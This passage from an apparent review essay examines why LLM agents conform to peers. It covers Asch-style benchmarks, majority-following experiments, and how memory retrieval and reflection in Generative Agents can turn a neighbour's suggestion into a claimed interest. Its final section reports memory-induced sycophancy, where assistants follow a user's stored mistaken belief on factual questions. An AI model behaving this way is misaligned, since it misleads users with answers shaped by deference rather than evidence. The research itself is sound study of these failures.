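Hao and colleagues' design separates these explanations better, although it concerns multiple-choice questions with correct answers. Starting from the same first answer each time, they asked an agent each question again under three separate conditions, with no peer information, with the peers' answers, or with the peers' answers and reasoning. In 37% of 5,200 cases, the agent changed its answer without any peer information. A before-and-after comparison would have wrongly counted those changes as peer influence.

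Where the agent's answer was stable on its own, it adopted a peer's answer, shown without reasoning, in 29.3% of cases. Some of this may be deference, but a peer's answer is also evidence, even without reasoning, as the example with three peers shows. In another 487 cases, the agent kept its answer when it saw only the peers' answers and changed it when it also saw their reasoning. These cases look most like persuasion. They include 146 corrections and 166 changes from a right answer to a wrong one, which can also be persuasion because a bad argument can convince an agent that isn't deferring to the speaker.

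The researchers also tested how much an argument's content mattered, using a single peer with a wrong answer and cases chosen because the agent seemed susceptible. Compared with a plain assertion, text that looked like reasoning but did not solve the question made GPT-4o 13 percentage points more likely to adopt the wrong answer and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 12 points less likely. Both models, and Qwen3-Plus, adopted the wrong answer more often when the peer gave a plausible argument about the actual question than when it gave the empty text. The content probably made a difference, though the plausible arguments were also longer. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites other work that replaces messages in a controlled way to separate the effect of receiving a message from the effect of its content.

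*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) comes closer to Isabella's case, because its 12 debate topics include whether pizza is better than sushi and whether Bach is a greater composer than Stravinsky. After each round, the researchers asked both agents about the debated statement and its negation, and kept these questions out of the agents' memory. They then estimated how much each change of opinion reflected the other agent's position, the model's default leaning or a tendency to agree with any statement.

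The default leaning explained the most in all six models. The other agent's position usually came second, and its effect tended to be larger than that of the default leaning in GPT-4o-mini and Grok, whose opinions moved least overall. But the formula treats the other agent's influence as proportional to the distance between the two opinions, so it doesn't separate an agent that found an argument about sushi convincing from one that gave way to whoever was speaking.

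### Four versions of Isabella's acceptance

Suppose Isabella is unsure whether she likes literature, and a neighbour reminds her that she borrowed three Shakespeare comedies last winter and stayed up late to finish them. She then agrees to the reading. This is learning, because the reminder is evidence of a taste she already had. If the neighbour has confused her with someone else and she doesn't remember borrowing the plays, she should not claim to like literature.

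In another version, the neighbour says that the comedies are full of feasts and quarrels that end in reconciliation, which is what she enjoys about running a cafe. She agrees because she finds this convincing. This is persuasion, so a weaker argument from the same neighbour should leave her less interested.

Alternatively, the neighbour only suggests a Shakespeare reading. Isabella calls it a lovely idea out of courtesy, but tells a friend the next day that she finds Shakespeare tedious. She may even put the reading on the programme because her guests want it, which is ordinary cooperation on a shared task. She arguably deferred to them about the plan, but her view of literature is unchanged.

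Finally, the neighbour makes her the same bare proposal, and when someone later asks her about literature, she says she is very interested in it. If she would have said the same about chess after a proposal for a chess evening, she has deferred about her own tastes.

| Explanation | The same words on an unsigned card | The neighbour's proposal without evidence or argument | A later question from someone outside the party |
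|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | She accepts, if she remembers the plays | No new interest | She says she likes literature and mentions the plays |
| Persuasion | She accepts | No new interest | She says she likes literature and can say why |
| Courtesy | She ignores it | She accepts | She says she does not care for literature |
| Deference | She ignores it | She accepts | She says she likes literature |

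The later question is the weakest of these tests, because an agent that accepts a neighbour's proposal out of politeness may also say yes to "Do you like literature?" out of politeness. A better test would offer the agent a free evening with several things to do and not mention the reading. This test would also need runs without a proposal, because Hao and colleagues saw many answers change without peer influence.

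*Generative Agents* does not print any arguments the residents may have made for the reading, so Isabella's reply could reflect deference, persuasion or politeness towards the interviewer. More than one of these explanations could be true, since Deutsch and Gerard observe that informational and normative influence commonly occur together. A polite "yes" could also become a claimed interest later if it enters her memory as excitement about the reading, because the model that answers the next question may have no record that she was only being polite.

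## When and why models yield to other agents

One reply is not enough to show whether Isabella deferred to her neighbours, but researchers have since run many controlled tests of how models respond to peers. Most are based on Asch's line-judging experiment, in which actors gave wrong answers. When the actors all named the same wrong line, participants agreed with them about 32% of the time, as Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani report in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). When one actor gave the right answer instead, the rate fell to about 5.5%.

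In the version for models, researchers replace the actors with scripted text. They write "Participant 1: C", "Participant 2: C" and so on into the prompt, then ask the model for its own answer. For the line task, Soffer and colleagues drew each line as a row of equals signs. The method doesn't require real participants, because a model receives a scripted answer and a live agent's answer as the same kind of text. The script keeps the pressure identical from trial to trial, but it leaves out how real agents influence one another and respond to objections.

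An answer counts as conformity only if it differs from what the model would have said alone. Soffer and colleagues therefore ask each question twice, first without peers and then in a fresh prompt with the peers' answers, and keep only the questions the model got right alone. Their conformity rate is the share of those questions on which the model switches to the peers' wrong answer.

Such questions have correct answers, unlike "Do you like literature?", so the results don't directly measure tastes. They can show how easily a model abandons an answer it was able to give, and which features of the peers make this more likely.

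### Peers with a track record

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built the BenchForm benchmark from 3,299 difficult multiple-choice questions about logic and language. They tested 11 models, each answering after six scripted peers. In one set-up, the peers simply gave a wrong answer. In another, they answered several earlier questions correctly and then all gave a wrong answer. In a third, they answered the earlier questions wrongly and then gave the right answer. Nobody told the model which earlier answers were correct.

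The table gives the share of questions that each model answered correctly alone and then got wrong with peers.

| Model | Peers wrong, no history | Peers wrong after a good record | Peers right after a bad record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

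Weng and colleagues call all of these conformity rates, but the last column measures how often models moved away from their peers. The peers were right on the final question, so a wrong answer meant disagreeing with them. The researchers think the models had learned to doubt these peers. Alternatively, a prompt full of wrong answers might make a model worse at the next question, regardless of who gave those answers. A run with the same earlier wrong answers but no peers on the final question would help to tell these explanations apart.

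The other two columns probably overstate conformity somewhat because they include every new error, even wrong answers that no peer gave. Hao and colleagues found that models also change some answers without peer influence.

A good record made peers more influential for four of the five models, though not for Gemma2-27B. With Llama3-70B, the error rate rose from 33.9% after one earlier round to 44.4% after five. This is partly sensible, since the odds calculation for three peers gives more weight to peers who are usually right. The behaviour of the small Qwen2-7B is harder to defend. It lost 95.3% of its correct answers when peers with no history were wrong and corrected 98.7% of its errors when they were right, so its answers depended almost entirely on its peers.

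In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) varied how often peers had previously agreed with a model. They used KAIROS, a simulated quiz with 3,000 test questions on reasoning, knowledge, common sense and creative problem-solving. They recorded the model's own answer to each question, then scripted peers to repeat or oppose it. A peer's "trust level" was the share of earlier rounds in which it had agreed with the model, from 0% to 100%. This measures agreement rather than accuracy, so a highly trusted peer may still be unreliable.

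Qwen2.5-14B kept 67.5% of its correct answers when peers who had never agreed with it proposed the most plausible wrong answer, but only 54.0% when the peers had always agreed with it. When the peers were right, past agreement raised the share of errors that the model corrected from 67.1% to 72.5%. If preferences respond similarly, agents that habitually agree with each other would also gain influence over each other's preferences. Smallville's residents, who rarely refused anything, would be good agents to test for this effect.

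### The same answer from a different group

A peer's record is at least some evidence about its next answer. Soffer and colleagues tested labels that carry much less information. They used 12 open-weight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks included the lines, science questions and logic puzzles. Seven peers agreed on a wrong answer, and the model had to reply with only a letter.

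With unlabelled peers, the models adopted the majority's wrong answer on 13.3% of trials. Random changes can explain only part of this, because a model that was merely unstable should have chosen the other wrong options at least as often, and those made up only 4.4% of answers across the study.

The researchers then added one sentence that assigned the model to a group and labelled each peer as a member of that group or the other. One version used arbitrary groups, Blue and Green. Another separated AI assistants from human participants, and a third separated the model's own family from GPT models. Average conformity across the three versions rose to 16.7% when the majority came from the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when it came from the other group.

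The question and the peers' answers were the same in both cases, so the difference between 16.7% and 7.6% is better evidence of deference than the original 13.3%, some of which may be a reasonable response to seven people disagreeing. Conformity dropped the most, to 4.2%, when a Blue model faced a Green majority, even though being in "Group Green" is no reason to think that someone is worse at logic puzzles.

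Models followed AI peers 17.4% of the time, more often than unlabelled peers, but they followed human majorities 11.8% of the time, which the researchers could not reliably distinguish from the baseline. Training to take human input seriously may offset the models' usual tendency to give outsiders less weight. Or the models may already treat an unlabelled "participant" as human, in which case the label would make no difference.

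Labels that suggest competence or good conduct had a larger effect. When the prompt gave no information about the model's own standing, conformity rose to 19.6% with a majority described as safety-aligned or safety-audited and fell to 6.2% with a majority that lacked the credential. A safety audit gives some reason to trust an agent, but little evidence that it can identify the longer of two lines.

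### A correct ally often fails to help

Asch's participants rarely followed the majority once one other person had given the right answer. In Soffer and colleagues' study, having one unlabelled correct peer among the seven did not reduce the models' conformity on average. Conformity was 14.1% with the correct peer and 13.3% without one, a difference that could be chance.

The results behind the average differed by model size. All four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed less with an ally, by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. Five smaller models conformed more, including Qwen2.5-7B, whose rate rose by 9.6 points. Among models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the conformity rate averaged 10.4% with no ally, 13.5% with one, 11.5% with two, 6.0% with three and 2.9% with four. These models gave up the wrong answer roughly when it stopped being the most common one. An ally seems to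 help people by showing that disagreement is possible, whereas these models behaved more as if they were counting votes.

Group labels made the result stranger.

| Who gives the wrong answer | No ally | Correct ally from the model's group | Correct ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

An outsider who gave the right answer made the model more likely to follow its own group's wrong one. The outsider may draw attention to the boundary between the groups, which would matter less if every peer had the same label. The effect was even larger with credentials. When a majority with the safety credential faced a correct peer without it, conformity reached 35.8%, the highest rate in the study.

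Other experiments conflict on whether allies reduce conformity. *Conformity and social impact on AI agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) adapted Asch's visual test to models that accept images. According to Soffer and colleagues' summary, even a small share of correct peers reduced conformity, and an even split nearly eliminated it. Larger models resisted better on simple tasks but were as vulnerable as small ones when a task was at the limit of their ability. Another group, however, found that one correct ally increased conformity in most models on multiple-choice questions. The effect of an ally probably depends on the task and how the prompt presents it, so Asch's result is a poor guide to whether one dissenting agent will keep the others from conforming.

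The comparison of 13.3% conformity for models with 32% for people also obscures differences between models and tasks. Llama-3.2-3B conformed on 40.8% of trials, while the other eleven models averaged about 11% and none exceeded 16.9%. On the line task alone, five of the 12 models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, exceeded the human rate. But these models often misjudge the rows of equals signs used as lines even when alone, whereas Asch chose lines that people could easily tell apart.

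Models may also resemble people because they have learned from text about these experiments. Their training text may well describe Asch's experiment, and Soffer and colleagues' prompt introduces the line task as "a visual perception study about line length judgment", so a model might recognise the experiment and reproduce the expected behaviour. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that this happens automatically. It compared models with the findings of 30 classic social experiments and scored how often the direction of an effect matched. The best model scored 0.847 when it predicted the findings but only 0.453 when it simulated the participants, so knowing how people behaved evidently does not ensure that a model will behave the same way.

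### Majority-following without a right answer

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024, later published in *Science Advances*), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia had agents choose between two arbitrary letters, k and z, so there was no correct answer. Half of the group started with each letter. At every step, the program picked one agent, showed it a list of the other agents and their letters, and asked which letter it wanted to support. The list did not include the agent's own earlier choice, so the experiment measures how agents follow others, not whether they give up a position of their own.

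The researchers describe the state of the group by a number m, the difference between the supporters of the two letters divided by the size of the group. If 30 agents out of 50 support k and 20 support z, m is 0.2. The probability that the next agent chooses k is approximately:

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1, and β, the majority force, is the only number that differs between models. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and at any value below 1, majorities gradually disappear. If β is 1, the agent chooses k with a probability of about 60% in the example, which reproduces the existing split. If β is 3, the probability is about 77%, so a small majority tends to grow.

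A lasting majority forms only if β is above 1. The researchers estimate that agents reach complete agreement quickly only if β exceeds about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or roughly 2 for 50 agents. In groups of that size, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached complete agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

The formula fitted nine of the ten models well. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception, and it leaned slightly against small majorities. The AlphaGalileo press release *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* quotes De Marzo as saying that all of the models followed the same law, but the preprint reports this exception.

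Isabella also ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. She rarely refused a suggestion, yet the same model was poor at following a majority. Her compliance may therefore be a different behaviour from the one De Marzo and colleagues measured. A neighbour who proposes a Shakespeare reading expects a reply from her, whereas an agent in the letter experiment reads a list and joins one side. However, Isabella had a persona, and the two studies may have used different releases of the model.

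A side result from De Marzo and colleagues may be more relevant to Isabella. When they named the options "yes" and "no" instead of k and z, the models preferred "yes" so strongly that the formula no longer fitted, even after the researchers randomly swapped the names to cancel the bias. An interviewer who asks Isabella whether she likes literature gives her the same two options, so some of her enthusiasm could come from a preference for the word "yes" rather than from an interest in Shakespeare or the neighbours' influence.

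For most models, the majority force weakened as groups grew. Agreement became impractical beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and about 80 for GPT-4o, while GPT-4 Turbo could still reach agreement in groups of about 1,000. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), which re-ran the experiment, attributes the limit to agents in large groups failing to register which letter is ahead, rather than being less inclined to follow it. De Marzo and colleagues had found no major difference between models or list lengths in simple counting tasks, so the explanation remains in dispute. The dispute matters little for a town where a suggestion usually comes from one neighbour at a time.

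Choosing a letter, like stating a taste, has no correct answer, but nothing in an agent's character favours k over z. A persona that dislikes poetry, by contrast, gives the agent a reason to resist its peers' suggestions. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing tastes by using 100 pairs of opinions. It reports that a model's tendency to follow the majority competes with its own bias towards particular positions. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) likewise reports that interaction can amplify or override a model's preferences, and can also create biases that the individual model did not have.

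### Values, attitudes and opinions

In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) asked about green energy, mandatory vaccination and responsible AI, with separate questions for values, beliefs, attitudes, opinions and intentions. One attitude question was whether the model had a positive feeling about green energy because it is a morally right choice. Each prompt told the model that it had previously answered "yes" or "no" and what share of its ten peers had answered the opposite, then asked for a final answer. They repeated every combination 30 times with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

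The chance that the model changed its answer followed an S-shaped curve as more peers disagreed. A few dissenting peers had little effect, but beyond a certain point each additional one made a large difference, until nearly every answer changed. The table shows, for the questions on green energy, roughly what share of peers had to disagree before the model changed its answer half the time.

| Kind of question | Starting from "yes" | Starting from "no" |
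|---|---|---|
| Values | 85% | 63% |
| Opinions | 80% | 62% |
| Intentions | 77% | 84% |
| Beliefs | 69% | 68% |
| Attitudes | 63% | 93% |

In a smaller test with one topic and one question framing, ChatGPT-4o-mini changed its answer much more easily, when around 40 to 50% of its peers disagreed. Half or more of the peers still agreed with its starting answer at those levels, so it was not following the majority. The request for a final answer may have acted as a cue to reconsider. The prompt also included the words "Taking into account your peers' responses", which is close to an instruction to give those responses weight.

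Of these experiments, this one comes nearest to stated preferences, since liking something is an attitude. In the table, peers talk Gemini out of a liking much more easily than into one, but the wording of the questions may explain part of that difference. Two of the three attitude questions asked whether the model felt positive *because of* morality or money, so a "no" could reject the reason while accepting the feeling. On those two, 95% of peers had to disagree before the model moved to "yes". On the third, which asked whether it felt positive about the benefits for the nation, the figure was 72%.

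A more basic problem is that the researchers assigned the starting answers. The prompt gave Gemini the answer that it did not value green energy. If the model would normally say "yes", then a move from "no" to "yes" may partly be a return to its default, triggered by the peers. Asking each question without any previous answer or peers would reveal that default. The same ambiguity affects Isabella, because little peer influence is needed if the model readily says that its characters love literature.

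Default leanings might also explain the results when Mehdizadeh and Hilbert let 100 agents influence one another's answers to a question about the financial benefits of green energy. When 80% started with "no", every run ended in unanimous agreement, usually within four or five rounds. When the same majority started with "yes", agents in several networks never agreed, including one network in which every agent was connected to every other.

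### Uncertainty as a cause

Uncertainty has the most consistent support of the proposed reasons for yielding, at least for factual questions. Soffer and colleagues ranked the nine tasks for each model by how hard the other eleven models found them. Conformity tended to rise with difficulty (an average correlation of 0.48). They also cite Zhu and colleagues (2025), who found that models conformed more in subjects where they were less accurate (a correlation of −0.78 across 57 subjects) and when they were less confident at first. Asch's human participants likewise conformed more when the lines they compared were closer in length.

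Informational influence would predict this, because seven other answers give more information to a model that is unsure of its own. When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to explain their reasoning before answering, conformity to unlabelled peers also fell, from 13.3% to 6.7%, perhaps because reasoning step by step let the models work out the answer. Most effects of group labels disappeared too. The rates were 8.1% for the model's own group and 5.6% for the other group, neither reliably different from the 6.7% for unlabelled peers. One exception was that an ally from the model's own group still lowered conformity to the other group, to 3.9%.

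Soffer and colleagues note from other work that reasoning can also make models less willing to accept a majority that is right. Reasoning may also help less with questions about tastes. A model can check the steps of a logic puzzle, but it has only Isabella's persona and memories to judge whether she likes literature. If these don't settle the question, more reasoning could just as well produce a better justification for "yes".

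If agents defer to peers because they are uncertain, peers should have the most influence over preferences missing from an agent's persona, less over those mentioned in passing and the least over those stated firmly. None of these studies tested this prediction. A test could give the same Shakespeare proposal to three versions of Isabella, one with no stated view of literature, one with a mild dislike and one with a strong dislike. If all three claimed to love literature afterwards, uncertainty would not be the main explanation for their deference.

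### Training as a cause

The evidence for Park and colleagues' suspicion about instruction tuning is more mixed. All ten models in the letter experiment were tuned assistants, but their majority forces differed greatly, and GPT-3.5 Turbo followed majorities only weakly. So instruction tuning alone does not determine how strongly a model follows a majority.

Soffer and colleagues also doubt that preference training, which rewards replies that people like, explains conformity. A peer in the prompt is a third party, and training did not reward the model for pleasing it. They argue that a general tendency to please cannot explain why a model agrees less with a peer labelled as an outsider than with an unlabelled one, or why AI peers raised conformity most. The argument is good when the peers' answers are just a list of letters, but weaker for a conversation in Smallville, where the neighbour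 speaks to Isabella directly and her model has to reply, much as it would to a user.

Training can change how much a model yields. In BenchForm, Llama3-8B gave up 61.1% of its correct answers when peers gave wrong ones, while its same-size successor, Llama3.1-8B, gave up 35.3%. Weng and colleagues mention larger and better training data as a possible reason but cannot isolate its effect from that of other changes.

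Song and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train models on quiz questions shown with the peers' responses and the correct answer. After training, the models kept their correct answers about 16 percentage points less often and corrected their errors about 7 points more often. When the peers gave the right answer, one small Llama model corrected 94.5% of its errors, up from 44.1% before training. But such training could make models worse when the peers gave a plausible wrong answer, which suggests that the models may have learned mainly to copy.

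Reinforcement learning, which rewarded models for correct final answers, gave better accuracy. The best version averaged 65.6% alone and 60.7% with peers, so rewarding correct answers evidently does not guarantee independence from peers. The paper is inconsistent about whether this training preserved robustness (how little accuracy changes when peers appear). Its abstract reports a decline compared with the original models. Its results section calls robustness comparable when the training included peers, with a drop of about 4% for 3-billion-parameter models and a gain of about 4% for larger ones.

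These comparisons show the effect of additional training on models that, as far as the paper indicates, were already instruction-tuned. All 12 of Soffer and colleagues' models were also instruction-tuned. A proper test of Park and colleagues' hypothesis would give the same persona and suggestion to a model before and after instruction tuning. The untuned version might need a story or script format to stay in character, which would complicate the comparison.

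Soffer and colleagues cite work on group bias in which untuned models already expressed solidarity with their own group and hostility towards others, and instruction tuning reduced the hostility. This suggests that the original training text is one source of the Blue and Green effect. But expressing hostility towards a group is different from rejecting its answer to a logic puzzle, which the tuned models still did.

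### Text and labels as causes

A simpler explanation is that models tend to continue patterns in their prompts. Seven lines ending in C make another C more likely, whoever the participants are. This fits the behavior of Qwen2-7B, which repeated almost any response from its peers, and of the smaller models that changed their answers only when the votes shifted.

Repetition cannot fully explain the conformity, because the same seven letters led to a conformity rate of 13.3% with no labels and 4.2% with a Green majority. But labels are also text, and Soffer and colleagues say they do not know whether "Group Blue" makes a model treat itself as a member of a group or only links a label to an expected answer. A useful control would present the same letters without participants, for instance as the output of a random generator. If a model still copied them, its behaviour would have little to do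 with other agents.

Small changes in wording mattered less in the letter experiment. De Marzo and colleagues tried five prompts, some of which replaced "friends" with "people", and the behavior of the most capable models hardly changed. Friendship therefore doesn't explain why these models follow a majority, although it could matter more in a long conversation than as one word above a list.

The effect of source identity is well established for the models that Soffer and colleagues tested, but it is modest, and reasoning removes most of it. It also requires two groups. Smallville's residents share a town and a model, and the account of the party doesn't divide them into camps, so group loyalty probably explains little of Isabella's behaviour. A designer could test this by having a visitor from a rival town make the Shakespeare proposal. The source would have mattered if Isabella then declined,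 but a general tendency to say yes would be the likelier cause if she accepted just as warmly.

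## How memory and retrieval carry a suggestion into later answers

In most of the conformity experiments, the peers' answers were in the same prompt as the question. But Isabella's interviewer asked about literature after her conversations about the party had ended, so the Shakespeare proposal could affect her answer only if the memory system put some trace of it back into the prompt.

### What the system stores

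Park and colleagues gave each agent a memory stream, a list of entries in plain English. Each entry has a description, the time it was created and the time the system last retrieved it. The basic entries, called observations, record what the agent did or perceived. Observations in the stream of an agent named Isabella include that the refrigerator is empty and that she and a customer, Maria Lopez, are talking about planning a Valentine's Day party.

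The entry about the party leaves out who raised the idea and whether either speaker liked it. If the system recorded the Shakespeare proposal the same way, Isabella's memory would contain an entry saying that she had discussed a Shakespearean reading. The researchers could trace what agents knew about the party to particular exchanges, so the memory stream also held the dialogue itself. But a model that later receives only the short entry has no record of whose idea the reading was.

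The paper does not name the resident who made the suggestion. It may have been Ayesha Khan, a student writing her thesis on the language of Shakespeare's plays. Klaus Mueller knew about the thesis and correctly described it as hers. If Isabella had also heard about it, her memories of Ayesha's work would also match a question about English literature, although they concern someone else's interest.

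Agents store their plans in the same stream. A single proposal could therefore add entries for the neighbour's words, Isabella's reply and a plan to hold the reading, but none saying that she enjoys Shakespeare.

### How the system chooses what to recall

An agent's full memory is too long for the prompt, and condensing all of it works badly. When Park and colleagues tried this with Isabella, her answer about what she was passionate about became vague talk of collaborations and a clean, organised cafe. Their system instead scores every memory against the current situation and fills the available space with the highest-scoring ones. The score has three parts:

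score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995 to the power of the number of game hours since the system last retrieved the memory, so it halves in a little under six game days. When the system creates a memory, the language model rates its importance as a whole number from 1 (purely mundane, such as brushing teeth) to 10 (extremely poignant, such as a break-up). It gave a 2 to cleaning up a room and an 8 to asking a crush out on a date.

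To measure relevance, the system converts the memory and the query into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It then computes their cosine similarity, which is higher when the vectors point in more similar directions.

Because these parts have different ranges, the system rescales each to run from 0 to 1 across the agent's memories:

rescaled value = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

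All three parts have a weight of 1, so the total can range from 0 to 3. The formula has no term for who made a remark, whose interest it describes or whether the agent agreed with it. Phrases from the persona get no extra weight either. They start out as ordinary memories and are ranked alongside everything the agent later hears.

### An example with four memories

Suppose an interviewer asks Isabella, "Do you like English literature?" and her stream contains only four memories. The numbers in the first three columns are invented.

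| Memory | Hours since last retrieval | Importance | Similarity | Rescaled recency | Rescaled importance | Rescaled relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona trait: she likes making guests feel welcome | 48 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 1.01 |
| A peer suggests a Shakespeare reading | 2 | 6 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Isabella politely replies that it is a lovely idea | 2 | 6 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 2.93 |
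| The refrigerator is empty | 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |

The trait's recency before rescaling is 0.995⁴⁸, or about 0.79. This is the lowest of the four, so it becomes 0. Its importance becomes (5 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 0.80, and its relevance becomes (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.75 − 0.05) ≈ 0.21. The suggestion has the highest value on all three measures, so it gets the maximum score.

The trait lost only 21% of its recency in 48 hours, but rescaling turned this small loss into the difference between 0 and 1. How much rescaling magnifies a loss depends on the least recently retrieved memory in the stream. If Isabella also had a memory that the system had not retrieved for 30 game days, the trait's rescaled recency would be 0.79 instead of 0. In a two-day simulation like Smallville's, rescaling therefore gives an especially low recency score to a persona trait that the system has not retrieved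 since the first morning.

A trait about welcoming guests has little to do with literature, so it may deserve its low rank. Suppose the persona had instead included the trait that Isabella finds Shakespeare tedious, with a similarity of 0.80 and the same age and importance. This memory would be the most relevant of the four, but it would score only 1.80, while the suggestion would score 2.93 and her polite reply 2.87. Without the recency term, the trait would score 1.80, only slightly below the suggestion's 1.93.

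The ranking would hardly matter with only four short memories, because they would all fit into the prompt. It matters when there are too many to fit. The 48 hours are also an assumption. Each retrieval resets a memory's recency, so a trait that the system uses often stays fresh, as does a suggestion that keeps coming up during the party planning.

Retrieval can also influence whether Isabella accepts the proposal. When another resident speaks to her, the system retrieves her memories of that resident and memories related to the latest remark. A proposal for a reading is likely to bring up other party plans. It would probably also bring up a dislike of Shakespeare, but it might not bring up a general preference for quiet evenings.

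### Turning a suggestion into an interest

The entries in the example show that someone suggested Shakespeare and that Isabella was polite about it. Reflection could turn these entries into a statement about her tastes. In Smallville, an agent reflects when the importance scores of its latest events total more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. About 25 events with an importance of 6 would reach that total, or 75 with an importance of 2, so a day of party conversations would prompt more reflection than a day of chores.

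The system first gives the model the agent's 100 most recent memories and asks for the three most salient high-level questions those memories can answer. For the agent Klaus, one question was what he is passionate about. The system then retrieves memories for each question and asks the model for five insights and the numbers of the memories that support each one. One insight was that Klaus "is dedicated to his research on gentrification". The system stores each insight as a new memory, with pointers to its evidence.

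Isabella's memory might record that she discussed a Shakespeare reading, called it a lovely idea and added it to the programme. From these three entries, the model could generate a new memory that she is interested in literature. The entries could all be accurate without supporting that conclusion. But the new memory would match the interviewer's question better than any of them, and it would no longer mention the neighbour.

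Later reflections can build on earlier ones. The evidence for Klaus's dedication included another reflection, that he enjoys reading a book on gentrification. Similarly, a conclusion that Isabella is interested in literature could support the further conclusion that she wants to promote the arts in town.

In her actual reply, Isabella said that she was very interested in literature and added that she was looking for ways to promote creativity and innovation in her community. She named no play and did not mention the reading. The added sentence might come from a reflection, from the proposal for a networking event or from the model's general idea of a community-minded host. We cannot tell which, because the paper does not include the memories behind her reply.

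The same kind of inference is useful elsewhere. Without access to her reflections, Maria Lopez did not know what to give Wolfgang Schulz for his birthday, although the two had often talked. With access, she said he was interested in mathematical music composition and suggested books or software. Removing reflection to protect Isabella's persona would also make agents worse at getting to know each other.

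### The suggestion enters the self-summary

Many of the system's prompts begin with a short description of the agent. To write it, the system retrieves memories that match queries such as "Isabella Rodriguez's core characteristics" and has the model summarise them. Two other queries cover the agent's daily occupation and its feelings about its recent progress in life. The system stores the description and updates it at regular intervals.

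A reflection that Isabella is interested in literature would be a good match for a query about her core characteristics. Once in the summary, it could influence her plans and conversations even when nobody had mentioned books. She might then propose a reading herself, and the record of that proposal would be new evidence of her interest. By then, the neighbour's original suggestion could rank too low for the system to retrieve it, but this would not affect the claim that she is interested in literature.

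The agent's name, age and basic traits don't have to compete for retrieval, because the system adds them directly to the summary. For Eddy Lin, John's son, the traits were friendly, outgoing and hospitable. Traits this broad don't determine whether an agent likes literature.

### The Smallville ablations measured believability

Park and colleagues tested parts of this design in an ablation study, comparing the full system with three versions that lacked some of its components. They interviewed agents under each version at the end of the two days and had crowdworkers write answers in the agents' voices for comparison. One hundred evaluators each watched a replay of an agent's life, with access to its memory stream, and ranked the answers by believability.

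| Version | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Answers written by crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

Memory made the answers more believable. But an evaluator who had watched Isabella plan a Shakespeare reading might find it believable that she now loves literature, so an agent that had drifted from its persona could score as well as one that had kept to it. The Smallville study did not count how many of an agent's stated interests came from its persona and how many from its neighbours. Suggestions could plausibly enter an agent's summary of itself through memory, but the study did not test whether they do.

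Researchers could use the saved memories to test the effect of the Shakespeare proposal without running the town again. They could delete the proposal and everything derived from it, ask Isabella the same question many times, and compare her answers with those she gives from the complete memory. The pointers from reflections to evidence would help them find the derived entries, although they would have to search for related plans separately. If she still said yes as often, memory of the proposal would not explain her answer.

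The study contains one clear case of agents' behavior changing as they accumulated memories. Many agents initially had lunch at the cafe, but some switched to the bar after learning about it, although the designers had intended it for meeting later in the day. The paper does not suggest that anyone talked them into it, so learning that an option exists may be enough to change what an agent chooses.

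### When remembered beliefs change factual answers

Later experiments tested whether an assistant's memories of its user, rather than an agent's memories of its peers, change its answers. In *MemSyco-Bench*, a benchmark with five tasks, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call it memory-induced sycophancy when an assistant lets a user's stored belief or preference decide an answer that should rest on something else.

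| Task | Remembered information and new request | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Objective fact judgment | The user associates Australia with Sydney and asks for its capital | Canberra |
| Contextual scope control | The user prefers the cheapest travel but is now travelling with tired parents, and knee pain is a concern | A direct or accessible route |
| Memory-evidence conflict | The user likes a familiar software model, but another is more accurate for the task | The more accurate model |
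| Valid memory selection | The user used to dislike music theory but has since asked to study it | Beginner-friendly theory resources |
| Personalised memory use | The user likes slow dramas with realistic characters and asks for a film | A film that suits this taste |

The researchers placed the relevant information in simulated conversations of about ten turns, then asked a final question without explaining how to use that information. They compared seven memory systems with a prompt that contained the full conversation. For factual questions, they also included a comparison with no memory.

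DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.3% of the factual questions correctly without memory and between 56.3% and 63.4% with the memory systems. The share of answers that followed the user's mistaken belief rose from 18.7% to between 32.0% and 42.7%. Accuracy fell nearly as much, to 61.7%, when the model was given the full conversation instead. On these questions, most of the harm evidently came from having the user's belief in the prompt, regardless of how it got there.

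Better retrieval would not solve the problem. Xiang and colleagues examined the errors of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. With three of the systems, 61–62% of its errors came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory, which the model then used badly.

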